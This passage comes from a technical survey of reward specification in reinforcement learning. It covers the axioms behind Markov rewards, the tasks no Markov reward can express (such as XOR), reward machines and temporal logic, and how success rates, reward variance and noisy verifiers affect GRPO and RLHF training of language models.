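which has exactly the form in the Markov Reward Theorem, with a new reward of 1 − 2⁻ʳ and a discount of 2⁻ʳ. The certain 5 now has a utility of about 0.97 and the gamble about 0.50, so the agent takes the 5.

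The Allais choices are a more serious challenge because they break independence, and adding memory cannot fix that. Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing people's goals from how they pursue them. This is a good answer for someone who sees the shared 89 per cent and wants to change their mind, but it is less convincing for someone who understands the argument and still values certainty for its own sake.

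Penalties for variance fall in between. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses another 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should always choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is 1. They attribute the difficulty to the fifth axiom. Giving the agent and the reward source a memory of the first number solves this example.

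As a general rule for ranking lotteries, though, "average minus variance" also breaks independence. A certain 0 scores 0, and a coin toss between 0 and 4 scores 2 − 4 = −2, so the certain 0 ranks higher. If each option is replaced by a lottery that gives 4 with 80 per cent probability and the original option otherwise, the scores become 0.64 and 2.16, and the ranking reverses. Ranking a free coin toss for 4 below nothing is hard to defend as a goal, so this case is better evidence against the variance penalty than against the independence axiom.

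### Several objectives

The driverless taxi has to balance safety, speed and energy use. A designer could score each of these separately and then combine the scores. Skalse and Abate prove that if one Markov reward can reproduce the combined ranking of policies, then some weighted sum of the separate rewards can do it too. They list four other natural rules for combining expected scores, all of which fail except in degenerate cases:

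| Rule | Where it goes wrong | Axiom rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Compare safety first, and speed only to break ties | No gain in speed makes up for the smallest loss of safety | Continuity |
| Compare each policy's worst score | Scores of (10, 0) and (0, 10) tie, but a coin toss between them averages (5, 5) and beats both | Independence |
| Count how many scores reach their targets | With a target of 5, scores of 4 and 0 tie, but averaging each with 6 gives 5 and 3 | Independence |
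| Maximise one score subject to a limit on another | A policy over the limit becomes acceptable when mixed with one well under it | Independence and continuity |

The last rule is very common in engineering. Suppose the taxi may use 10 units of energy on average. Plan A earns £5 and uses 8 units, while plan B earns £9 and uses 12, so the rule prefers A. If a coin toss first decides whether the taxi follows the plan or stays parked, both plans are within the limit on average, and the rule prefers B because it earns more. But when the coin lands heads, the taxi uses 12 units, which the rule allows only because the coin could have landed tails. Bowling and colleagues object to this dependence on events that never happened. Their objection is persuasive for a single trip. An operator with a thousand taxis and a cap on total emissions has a better case for using averages, because the parked taxis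 exist. The history to evaluate is then the fleet's, not one taxi's.

Shakerinava and colleagues show that when preferences satisfy every axiom except continuity, the reward becomes a list of numbers that the agent compares in strict order of priority. In one of their examples, an agent gives up a large reward on its right because the path to the left is safer. From another starting point, where both directions are equally safe, it goes right and collects the reward. Under mild conditions, such problems still have a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, which constrained problems may lack.

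They acknowledge that goals which allow no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice. A taxi that gave strict priority to avoiding crashes would stay in the garage if that were even slightly safer. In a known environment, a large penalty for crashing can often produce the same behavior as strict priority. Suppose any two policies under consideration either have the same crash risk or differ by at least one in a million, and their other rewards differ by at most 100. Then any penalty above 100 million will rank the safer policy higher.

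### "Reward is enough" and its critics

The best-known dispute over single-number rewards began when *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) made the broader claim that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". This is a hypothesis about where perception, language and social skill come from, whereas Sutton's is about which goals a reward can express. The paper also argued that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and various attitudes to risk, and that methods built for special cases, such as problems with several objectives, tend not to generalise.

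In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that the general case is a list of rewards, not a single reward as Silver and colleagues claim. A single reward is a list of length one, so a method that handles lists also handles single rewards, but not the other way round. They add that some goals, such as strict priorities (which violate continuity), can't be expressed as a single number, and that weighted sums can miss good compromises.

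Suppose three routes score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for comfort and speed. Any weighted average of the two scores gives at least one of the extreme routes 5 or more and the compromise only 4, so the compromise never wins. Alternating between the extremes averages (5, 5), so a designer who cares about long-run averages loses nothing. A designer who wants every trip to be tolerable could score each trip by the lower of its two totals. This scoring is consistent with the four classical axioms and breaks only the fifth, because the value of more comfort depends on the totals so far. A reward source that tracks both totals can still give a single number at the end of the trip, so the example is a good argument against weighted sums but not against single-number rewards in general.

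Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Evolution may have a single criterion, reproductive success, but animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and pain. They conclude that one signal could not combine these drives, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for days. That doesn't follow, because a single reward can penalise pain heavily and hunger lightly at each moment. Singh and colleagues' simulated animal, for example, had one reward value for each combination of hunger and thirst. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the Markov Reward Theorem on its own terms, but distinguishes a terminal goal that operates across generations from instrumental goals, such as regulating temperature, that operate within a lifetime.

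Their most practical argument is that separate scores help a learner adapt when its goal changes, even if the goal satisfies all five axioms before and after the change. A taxi trained on a reward weighted 70 per cent for speed and 30 per cent for safety receives only the total, so if the city changes the weights, the taxi has no record of how its driving affected safety. A taxi that received both scores could learn about each and adapt almost immediately.

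### Goals about what is possible

Skalse and Abate identify another kind of goal that is hard to express with rewards. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which requires the robot to keep the ability to go back, even if it never does. They call such tasks modal because the tasks concern what could happen as well as what does.

A robot walks through a door and continues down a corridor in each of two buildings that look identical. In one building the door locks behind the robot, and in the other it stays open. The robot's observations and actions are the same in both, but it has obeyed the instruction in only one. This goal need not break any of the five axioms, but it conflicts with the earlier assumption that a goal is a preference over histories regardless of the environment that produced them.

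Skalse and Abate prove that, for any one known environment, an ordinary reward can reproduce the modal ranking of policies. But no single ordinary reward can do so in every environment, unless the modal part makes no real difference. A designer with a plan of the building could penalise walking through the locking door, but would first have to inspect every door, and then repeat the inspection for each new building.

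## Which behaviours a reward can single out in a given environment

The five axioms describe goals in general, without reference to a particular environment. A designer usually wants particular behaviour in a particular environment. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that there is not always a reward that singles out the desired behaviour.

The analysis involves a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and writes a reward function, and a learning agent, Bob, who knows nothing of the task and maximises whatever reward she writes. Alice may know every detail of the environment, but her reward must be Markov, meaning it cannot depend on earlier steps. Bob's policies are deterministic, so he always takes the same action in the same state. The proofs concern only which policies rank highest under the reward, not how quickly Bob would learn.

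### Three kinds of task

Alice can specify her task in any of three ways:

| Kind of task | What Alice specifies | What the reward must do |
|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | The policies she would be happy with | Give each of them a higher return than every other policy |
| Policy ordering | Which policies are better than which, with ties and gaps allowed | Give policies returns that agree with every comparison |
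| Trajectory ordering | Which sequences of states and actions, all of one length, are better than which | Give sequences returns that agree with every comparison |

A trajectory ordering can express requirements such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least get halfway within twenty", which would be hard to see in a list of policies.

A reward can single out a set of acceptable policies in a strict or a loose sense. In the strict sense, all acceptable policies must tie for the highest return. In the loose sense, their returns may differ, as long as each acceptable policy earns a higher return than every unacceptable one.

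### A task that no Markov reward can express

Suppose a cleaning robot alternates between a kitchen and a hall on a fixed timetable, so its actions have no effect on where it goes next. In each room it can vacuum or mop. Alice wants it to use a different tool in each room and doesn't mind which tool goes where. (Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or", or XOR.)

Because the timetable is fixed, each room contributes to the return separately. Let Kᵥ be the total discounted reward from all visits to the kitchen if the robot vacuums there, and Kₘ the total if it mops. Let Hᵥ and Hₘ be the same totals for the hall. The four policies then have these returns:

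| | Vacuum the hall | Mop the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum the kitchen | Kᵥ + Hᵥ | Kᵥ + Hₘ (acceptable) |
| Mop the kitchen | Kₘ + Hᵥ (acceptable) | Kₘ + Hₘ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to Kᵥ + Kₘ + Hᵥ + Hₘ, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If the acceptable policies tie for the highest return, M, then the unacceptable returns must also add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both equal M. All four policies then tie, so the reward does not express the task.

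The loose version also fails, because two numbers cannot both be larger than two others if the two pairs have the same sum. The proof does not depend on the discount. Abel and colleagues add that the task stays inexpressible even if Alice can choose how actions move the robot between the two states.

For other tasks, a reward can satisfy the loose version but not the strict one. If Alice accepts anything except mopping both rooms, the strict version is impossible. For the three acceptable policies to tie, Hᵥ must equal Hₘ and Kᵥ must equal Kₘ, and then mopping both rooms ties as well. A reward of 1 for vacuuming and 0 for mopping satisfies the loose version, because it gives the three acceptable policies positive returns and the fourth a return of 0.

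### A menu for each state

Skalse and Abate give a general rule for the strict version, where "optimal" means best from every state. A reward can make a set of policies exactly the optimal ones if and only if there is some choice of permitted actions for each state such that the set consists of all the policies that take only permitted actions.

A reward can single out any set of policies defined by menus if it gives 0 for each action on the menu and −1 for every other action. It can't single out any other set, because when two actions are both optimal in a state, a policy can take either and remain optimal, whichever optimal actions it takes in other states. The cleaning task would need both tools on both menus, but those menus would also allow the robot to mop everywhere.

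A reward cannot single out "always move in the same direction" for the same reason. Suppose a robot can start in any cell of a 3 × 3 grid, and Alice accepts four policies: left everywhere, right everywhere, up everywhere and down everywhere. A reward that made all four optimal would make every direction optimal in every cell. All 262,144 possible policies would then be optimal, including ones that move in circles.

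The rule also prevents Alice from requiring randomness. No Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if the mixture is optimal then so is playing rock every time.

A reward also cannot single out what the robot should do in states it never reaches. Suppose the hall is locked, so the robot never leaves the kitchen. Alice wants it to vacuum the kitchen and, if it ever gets into the hall, to mop there. A policy of vacuuming everywhere has the same return as the one she wants, because the robot never collects any reward in the hall. Bowling and colleagues treat this case separately from XOR, which violates their fifth axiom. Here the two policies produce identical histories, so a preference between them does not count as a goal in their framework.

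Alice may still have good reason to care, since someone could unlock the hall after training. She can start some attempts in the hall so that its rewards affect the return, but this doesn't help with the XOR task.

### Finding a reward, or proving that none exists

Alice does not have to search for a reward by trial and error. The return of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards:

return of π = Σ ρ(s, a) × R(s, a)

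Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and ρ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes that action in that state. Alice knows the environment, so she can calculate every ρ, and the rewards are the only unknowns.

Abel and colleagues turn Alice's requirements into a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. In the strict version, all acceptable policies must have equal returns, and the unacceptable policies they are compared with must have returns at least ε lower. The programme finds the rewards that maximise ε. The rewards must stay within some range, because doubling them all would double ε. If the largest ε is positive, the rewards that produce it meet Alice's requirements, and otherwise no reward function does.

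In the cleaning example, the programme requires both Kᵥ + Hᵥ + ε and Kₘ + Hₘ + ε to be at most M. Adding these gives 2M + 2ε ≤ 2M, so ε cannot be positive and there is no solution.

The programme compares the acceptable policies only with their neighbours, meaning unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Comparing them with every other policy would take too long. An environment with ten states and four actions has more than a million deterministic policies, but each differs from just 30 others in a single state.

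This shortcut works because any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without the return ever falling. A path of such changes that starts from an acceptable policy never leaves the acceptable set, because the first policy outside would be a neighbour with a lower return. The optimal policy it reaches is therefore acceptable. A path from an unacceptable policy to that optimal policy must pass through a neighbour before it enters the set. This neighbour is at least as good as the starting policy but worse than every acceptable policy, so the starting policy is also worse than every acceptable policy.

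The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of Alice's specification. This helps less when the specification is a complete policy ordering, because in the ten-state environment Alice would have to rank a million policies before the computer could start.

The method also requires that each reward can be any number. Abel and colleagues prove that if Alice specifies comparisons between policies and every reward must be 0 or 1, as with a pass-or-fail verifier, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class that includes many scheduling and logic puzzles. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a reward-design problem, so that finding suitable rewards also solves the puzzle. Each statement in the puzzle becomes a final state, with a reward of 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. To encode "at least one of these three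 statements is true", the proof adds an action that leads to one of the three states at random, and requires that action to have a higher expected reward than one that always earns 0.

If the robot will work in several known environments, Alice can put all their constraints into one programme. But there may be no single reward that works in all of them, even when each environment has one that works there. Suppose a robot starts at random in a lounge or an office and has two buttons. Alice wants it to press button 1 in the lounge and button 2 in the office. In the first building, button 1 keeps the robot where it is and button 2 moves it to the other room. The desired presses bring it to the lounge and keep it there, so a reward for being in the lounge expresses the task. In the second building the buttons have the opposite effects, so the desired presses take the robot to the office and keep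 it there, and Alice has to reward being in the office instead.

This example depends on a reward based only on which room the robot is in. If the reward could also depend on which button the robot presses, rewarding the right press would work in both buildings. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts exist for rewards that depend on actions, but their proof does not cover such rewards.

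### How often rewards fail in small environments

Abel and colleagues ran the linear programme on random tasks in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many a reward could express. They varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the environment and how much the acceptable policies differed.

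In nearly every setting, some of the tasks were inexpressible. Rewards could express noticeably more tasks in the loose version than in the strict one. Fewer tasks were expressible when the acceptable policies differed more, because any policy that combines optimal actions from each state is also optimal. If two optimal policies visit all four states and choose different actions in each, their choices can be combined in 16 ways, so the reward also makes 14 unwanted policies optimal.

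These results show that inexpressible tasks also occur outside specially built examples. But they are weak evidence of how often a real designer will run into one, because people don't choose acceptable policies at random. For example, "Clean the kitchen, using either tool" is a natural request, and it fits the menus.

A second experiment tested whether an agent could learn from a reward that the programme had generated. It used a 4 × 3 grid with a goal, a fire and a wall, taken from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. The agent slips 35 per cent of the time, moving at right angles to the direction it chose. Two extremely cautious policies counted as acceptable. Next to the fire, both take a safer sideways action and rely on slips to make progress.

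The learner used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each cell. Over 50 runs of 250 attempts each, it quickly found an acceptable policy with the designed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended up slightly further from the acceptable policies on average. Nothing in the usual reward favours those two policies, so this result does not make it a worse reward. The designed reward also had the large advantage of being calculated from a complete description of what the robot should do.

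Bowling and colleagues see something close to that advantage as a flaw in defining goals by behaviour. They argue that if a goal is just a policy, an intelligent agent can only carry out the policy or restate it in another form. Their own definition, based on preferences between histories, leaves the agent to work out how to achieve the goal.

This is a strong objection to using the linear programme in practice, since if Alice can list the acceptable policies, she could give Bob one of them and skip the training. The objection matters much less for the impossibility proofs, because someone can want a different tool in each room without having listed any policies, and no Markov reward can express that wish.

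### Giving the reward a memory

The XOR proof relies on the Markov restriction, which prevents the reward from depending on what the robot did in the last room. Abel and colleagues accept that this restriction causes the failures they describe, but they point out that letting the reward depend on past behaviour may require a different set of states.

In a DeepMind blog post with the same title as the paper, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that should go all the way around a grid, clockwise or anticlockwise. Suppose the grid is 3 × 3 with the centre blocked, so that eight cells form a ring, and the robot starts in a corner. A reward that makes both routes optimal would have to make both directions optimal in every cell, so moving back and forth between two cells would be optimal too. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, not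 just on which cell it is in.

A reward machine can keep track of this. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite set of internal states, with rules for moving between them when certain events happen and for what reward to pay. A separate labelling function detects the events. This machine would work for the ring:

| Machine state | Robot moves clockwise | Robot moves anticlockwise |
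|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Switch to "clockwise" | Switch to "anticlockwise" |
| Clockwise | No change | End the attempt with reward 0 |
| Anticlockwise | End the attempt with reward 0 | No change |

If the robot gets back to its starting corner without turning round, the machine outputs a reward of 1 and the attempt ends. A full circuit takes eight moves, so with a discount of 0.9, going round in either direction gives a return of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Every other policy has a return of 0.

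This robot has to be able to see the machine's state, just as the care robot needed a record of the pills it had given. The reward is then Markov again and standard algorithms work, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains. The idea predates reward machines. *Rewarding Behaviors*, a paper on planning, presents an algorithm that converts a problem with history-dependent rewards into an equivalent one with Markov rewards.

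A larger problem is that the robot must learn what to do in up to 24 situations, because the ring has eight cells and the machine has three states. Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce the amount of experience needed by using each step several times. In one of their tasks, a robot earns a reward for fetching coffee and taking it to an office without stepping on any decorations. If it wanders into the office before finding the coffee, ordinary Q-learning teaches it only that the office is a bad place to look for coffee. Their method also calculates what would have happened if the robot had been carrying coffee, so the robot learns the way to the office from the same step.

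Someone also has to build the machine and a reliable detector for its events. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) makes an environment Markov by adding a "perfect" machine state to what the agent observes. A household robot whose camera sometimes mistakes tea for coffee would have an imperfect machine state.

A finite machine has limited memory, so it cannot check that a robot has returned as many books as it borrowed if the number of books is unlimited. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) handles counting tasks with a language that has its own memory, while *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the machines themselves. With an unlimited count, however, a learner cannot list every situation in advance.

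Temporal logic is another way to describe behaviour over time, using formulas with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A policy's score is the probability that it satisfies the formula. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that a formula states what should happen, while a reward machine specifies how to reward it. Formulas can also describe an endless future, which reward machines cannot.

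That makes formulas strict, perhaps stricter than the designer wants. Suppose a robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a vase at every step, forever. The probability that it never breaks the vase is 0, and it is still 0 for a robot ten times as careful. A reward with a penalty of 1 for the breakage and a discount factor of 0.9 does favour the more careful robot, because the expected penalties are about 0.01 and 0.001.

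Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying objectives and prove that temporal logic and reward machines can each express tasks that the other cannot. Reward machines cannot reproduce a score that changes abruptly as soon as a policy stops being perfect. A temporal logic formula is either true or false, so in an environment without chance it cannot rank three deterministic policies as best, middle and worst. The researchers argue that none of the 17 is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise.

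Memory does not help with states that the robot never reaches, and it cannot make acting randomly the only optimal choice. A machine that remembered earlier games could reward a robot for playing rock, paper and scissors equally often, but the robot could earn the full reward by playing them in a fixed order, and an opponent would soon notice the pattern.

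## What the learner needs from the signal in order to improve

The reward for a full circuit of the eight-cell ring matches exactly what its designer wants. A robot that picks its direction by coin toss at each step will complete the circuit about once in 128 attempts, because after its first move it must go the same way seven more times. On a ring of 40 cells, the same robot would succeed about once in 550 billion attempts. The reward is just as correct on the larger ring, and the best policy is just as simple, but the robot will almost certainly never earn the reward, so it will have nothing to learn from.

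### Some attempts have to succeed

Language models run into the same difficulty on hard problems. Many of them learn from verifiers through Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a version of the policy gradient that DeepSeek made popular in 2025 with its R1 model. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe how it works. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and a verifier gives each response a reward. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group to get a number called the advantage:

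advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. As in any policy gradient method, a positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong response gets −0.38. If four are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. If none are correct, or all of them are, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (A tiny constant added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero.)

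Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸:

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group of eight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a model that succeeds 99 per cent of the time also gets a mixed group only 7.7 per cent of the time. That matters less than repeated failure at the start of training, because a model that succeeds so often has little left to learn. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained models to prove theorems, rewarding only finished proofs. In each run, about 16 of the 40 training iterations produced no useful update because every attempt had failed.

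Drawing more attempts helps, but it can take a lot of compute. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, a group needs 693 attempts to have an even chance of including a success.

Even then, a single success is a noisy guide to what the model should change. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, show that the signal-to-noise ratio of an attempt is at most the square root of the success rate. The signal is the average adjustment to the model in some direction, and the noise is the typical size of the adjustment from one attempt. With a reward of 1 or 0 and no average subtracted, only successes cause any adjustment. Let s be the adjustment from a success, and let E stand for the average over successes. Then

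signal / noise = p·E[s] / √(p·E[s²]) ≤ √p

because an average is never larger than the square root of the average square. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the ratio is at most 0.1. Averaging over n attempts multiplies it by √n, so the learner needs about 100 attempts to bring the ratio up to 1. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent it needs about 1,000.

A low success rate does not always prevent learning. Song and colleagues used GRPO to train Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model on a puzzle called Binary Matrix, raising its accuracy from 0.1 to 12.5 per cent. An average of 0.1 per cent may include a few puzzles that the model solves fairly often, and what it learns from them can carry over to the others.

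The learner improved much more with written critiques, which can identify a mistake in a way that a reward of 0 cannot. A larger model critiqued each attempt, the learner revised its answer, and training then made the learner more likely to give good revised answers on its first attempt. This raised accuracy on the Binary Matrix puzzle to 97.6 per cent. GRPO did nearly as well on this puzzle when it trained on the whole exchange, including the critique. On two other puzzles, GRPO trained this way stayed below 40 per cent, while training on the revised answers took the model above 80.

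A model learns most from prompts of medium difficulty. Rad and colleagues calculate that, with a perfect verifier, the model's success rate p on a prompt rises at a speed proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2). Improvement is fastest when the model succeeds half the time, and about 127 times slower when it succeeds 1 per cent of the time.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

When p is exactly 0, that speed is 0 too. Rad and colleagues conclude that training with a verifier can make a model's existing approaches more common but cannot reliably take it beyond them. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so p is never exactly 0. But a success rate of one in a trillion has practically the same effect, because a training run that draws ten million responses will almost certainly contain no successes.

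*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this idea using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Models trained with verifiers beat their starting models at pass@1 but did worse when k was large. The starting models could already produce the solutions that the trained models found. The paper concludes that training sharpened existing abilities without adding new ones. Training on another model's worked solutions, by contrast, could introduce new patterns of reasoning.

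A model can improve at pass@1 while solving fewer problems overall. Suppose it solves problem A half the time and problem B 2 per cent of the time. After training, it always solves A and never solves B. Its pass@1 rises from 26 to 50 per cent, but its pass@200 falls from 99 to 50 per cent.

Something like this has happened with a weaker kind of reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a study in which three models received rewards for agreeing with their own most common answers. Together, the models stopped solving 21.6 per cent of problems and learned to solve 0.7 per cent, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose.

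Pass@k at large k can reward guessing. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 100, a model that guesses at random has an 87 per cent chance of finding it within 200 tries. Some of the starting models' advantage may therefore come from lucky guesses instead of sound reasoning.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on newly generated arithmetic problems. With correct rewards, the model surpassed the best it had managed in 16 tries before training, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not. The two papers do not contradict each other, because 16 tries is a much easier standard than the large values of k at which starting models tend to win.

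*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can take a model beyond its starting abilities. Suppose a problem needs two skills, and the model applies each correctly 1 per cent of the time. It will solve the problem once in 10,000 tries. If it first practises each skill separately on easier problems until it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, it will solve the combined problem 81 per cent of the time.

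Whether that is a new ability or a sharper old one depends partly on definitions. The mathematics of a single prompt shows only that a reward cannot reinforce a success that never occurs on that prompt. It does not show how much a model can improve from successes on other prompts, and experiments with a fixed set of problems and modest compute cannot settle that either.

### Likely responses have to earn different rewards

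A pass-or-fail reward with success probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), so the variance is low when success is rare. A reward model gives graded scores, so eight responses will rarely receive identical scores, but the scores may still be so close that the learner barely changes.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward variance from accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the right order. Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses drawn from the current policy.

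Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a clear explanation, a passable one and a confusing one. One reward model scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both rank every pair correctly, but the first model's scores have 1,600 times the variance. Multiplying the second model's scores by 40 would make the variances equal, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even on a common scale, variance can be low if a reward model's scores differ mainly between responses that the policy rarely writes.

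Their main theorem concerns RLHF with a policy gradient. Let V be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the prompts. The time that the expected reward takes to rise by any fixed amount satisfies

time ≥ C × V^(−1/3)

where C depends on the size of the rise, the KL penalty, the length of the responses and the neural network. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The same limit applies to the true reward as to the reward model's score.

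The proof relies on how language models turn internal scores into probabilities. In such models, low reward variance makes the gradient small, so the parameters move little at each step. Razin and colleagues also show that the gradient's rate of change is small, which rules out the gradient growing quickly after a few steps.

The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It also gives only a minimum time, so high variance does not guarantee that learning will be fast or in the right direction. GRPO complicates this result because it divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences within a group. But the division magnifies the reward model's mistakes by the same factor, and Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for GRPO.

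A second theorem considers a simplified policy that stores a separate number for each response. It shows that training this policy with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training it with a model that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly can raise it quickly. The inaccurate model works because it gives one good response a much higher reward than all the others, so the policy learns to write that response even if the model ranks the others badly.

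To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They needed a true reward that they could measure, so they used an existing reward model called ArmoRM to play that role. They then trained five new reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. A sixth reward kept the true reward's ranking of every pair but squeezed the scores closer together. These were four of the rewards they compared:

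| Reward used in training | Variance at the start | Accuracy on Pythia's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. But with longer training on a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

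Across the five trained reward models and the squeezed reward, the gain in true reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with variance and at 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. The exact values mean little, because there were only six rewards and the researchers designed one of them to be poor for training. The slow progress under the squeezed reward is better evidence, because that reward differs from the true reward only in how far apart the scores are.

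The variance of a reward model's scores also depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model makes fine distinctions between good essays but gives every bad essay the same low score. A policy that writes good essays can learn from these scores, but one that writes only bad essays can't, because it gets the same score every time.

Razin and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained several Pythia and Llama models with four publicly available reward models. Which reward model raised the true reward most depended on the starting policy. The scores from one reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy and rose the most in training, but the model was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much. A designer therefore cannot tell from an accuracy ranking which reward model to use for a particular policy.

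Accuracy can be enough when the policy isn't being trained. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores affects the choice, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however close together its scores are.

### Random errors have to leave the signal better than chance

Real verifiers make mistakes. A false positive is a reward for a wrong response, and a false negative is a reward of 0 for a correct one. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the chance that the verifier accepts a correct response, and let FPR, the false-positive rate, be the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average reward is p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR. GRPO subtracts the average, which in a large group leaves

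correct response: TPR − average = (1 − p)(TPR − FPR)

incorrect response: FPR − average = −p(TPR − FPR)

GRPO then divides both by the standard deviation, which is positive, so their signs don't change. Correct responses become more likely when TPR − FPR is positive and less likely when it is negative. Rad and colleagues call this difference J, after Youden's index, a measure of how well a test separates two groups.

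Suppose a model answers 20 per cent of questions correctly, and the verifier accepts 70 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, is 0.3, and the average reward is 0.46. Correct answers score 0.24 above that average, and wrong ones 0.06 below it, on average. About 70 per cent of the rewards go to wrong answers because there are more of them, but training still favours the correct ones.

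If the verifier accepts 50 per cent of correct answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones, J is −0.1 and the average reward is 0.58. Correct answers on average score 0.08 below that and wrong ones 0.02 above it, so the model gets worse.

A verifier can fail this condition even if most of its verdicts are right. Suppose a model is correct 5 per cent of the time, and a verifier accepts 1 per cent of the model's correct answers and 2 per cent of its wrong ones. The verifier is right 93 per cent of the time, mainly because it rejects wrong answers, but J is −0.01.

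Rad and colleagues tested the condition on Python programming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, on 10,239 problems, with eight attempts at each problem and no KL penalty. They graded the attempts with unit tests, then flipped verdicts at random to produce the error rates they wanted. They ran each setting five times, then measured how many of 594 new problems the model solved on its first try. Before training, it solved about 12.8 per cent.

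| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

Accuracy collapsed when J was slightly negative, hardly changed when J was zero, and improved when J was positive. The theory had predicted that the effect would change direction at zero.

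At a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, possibly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. At a success rate of 12.8 per cent, the verifier with only false negatives gives few rewards, and their standard deviation is about 0.19, compared with about 0.44 for the verifier with only false positives. At first, the average push towards correct answers is therefore about 2.3 times as strong with only false negatives. Once the model answers nearly every question correctly, the same calculation gives a stronger push with only false positives.

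*Rate or Fate?* also makes a stronger prediction. As long as J is above zero, random errors should only slow training down, and the model should eventually become as accurate as it would with a perfect verifier. At a J of 0.5, it would need roughly twice as many steps. The experiment cannot confirm this because training stopped after two passes through the problems, when the noisier runs were still behind.

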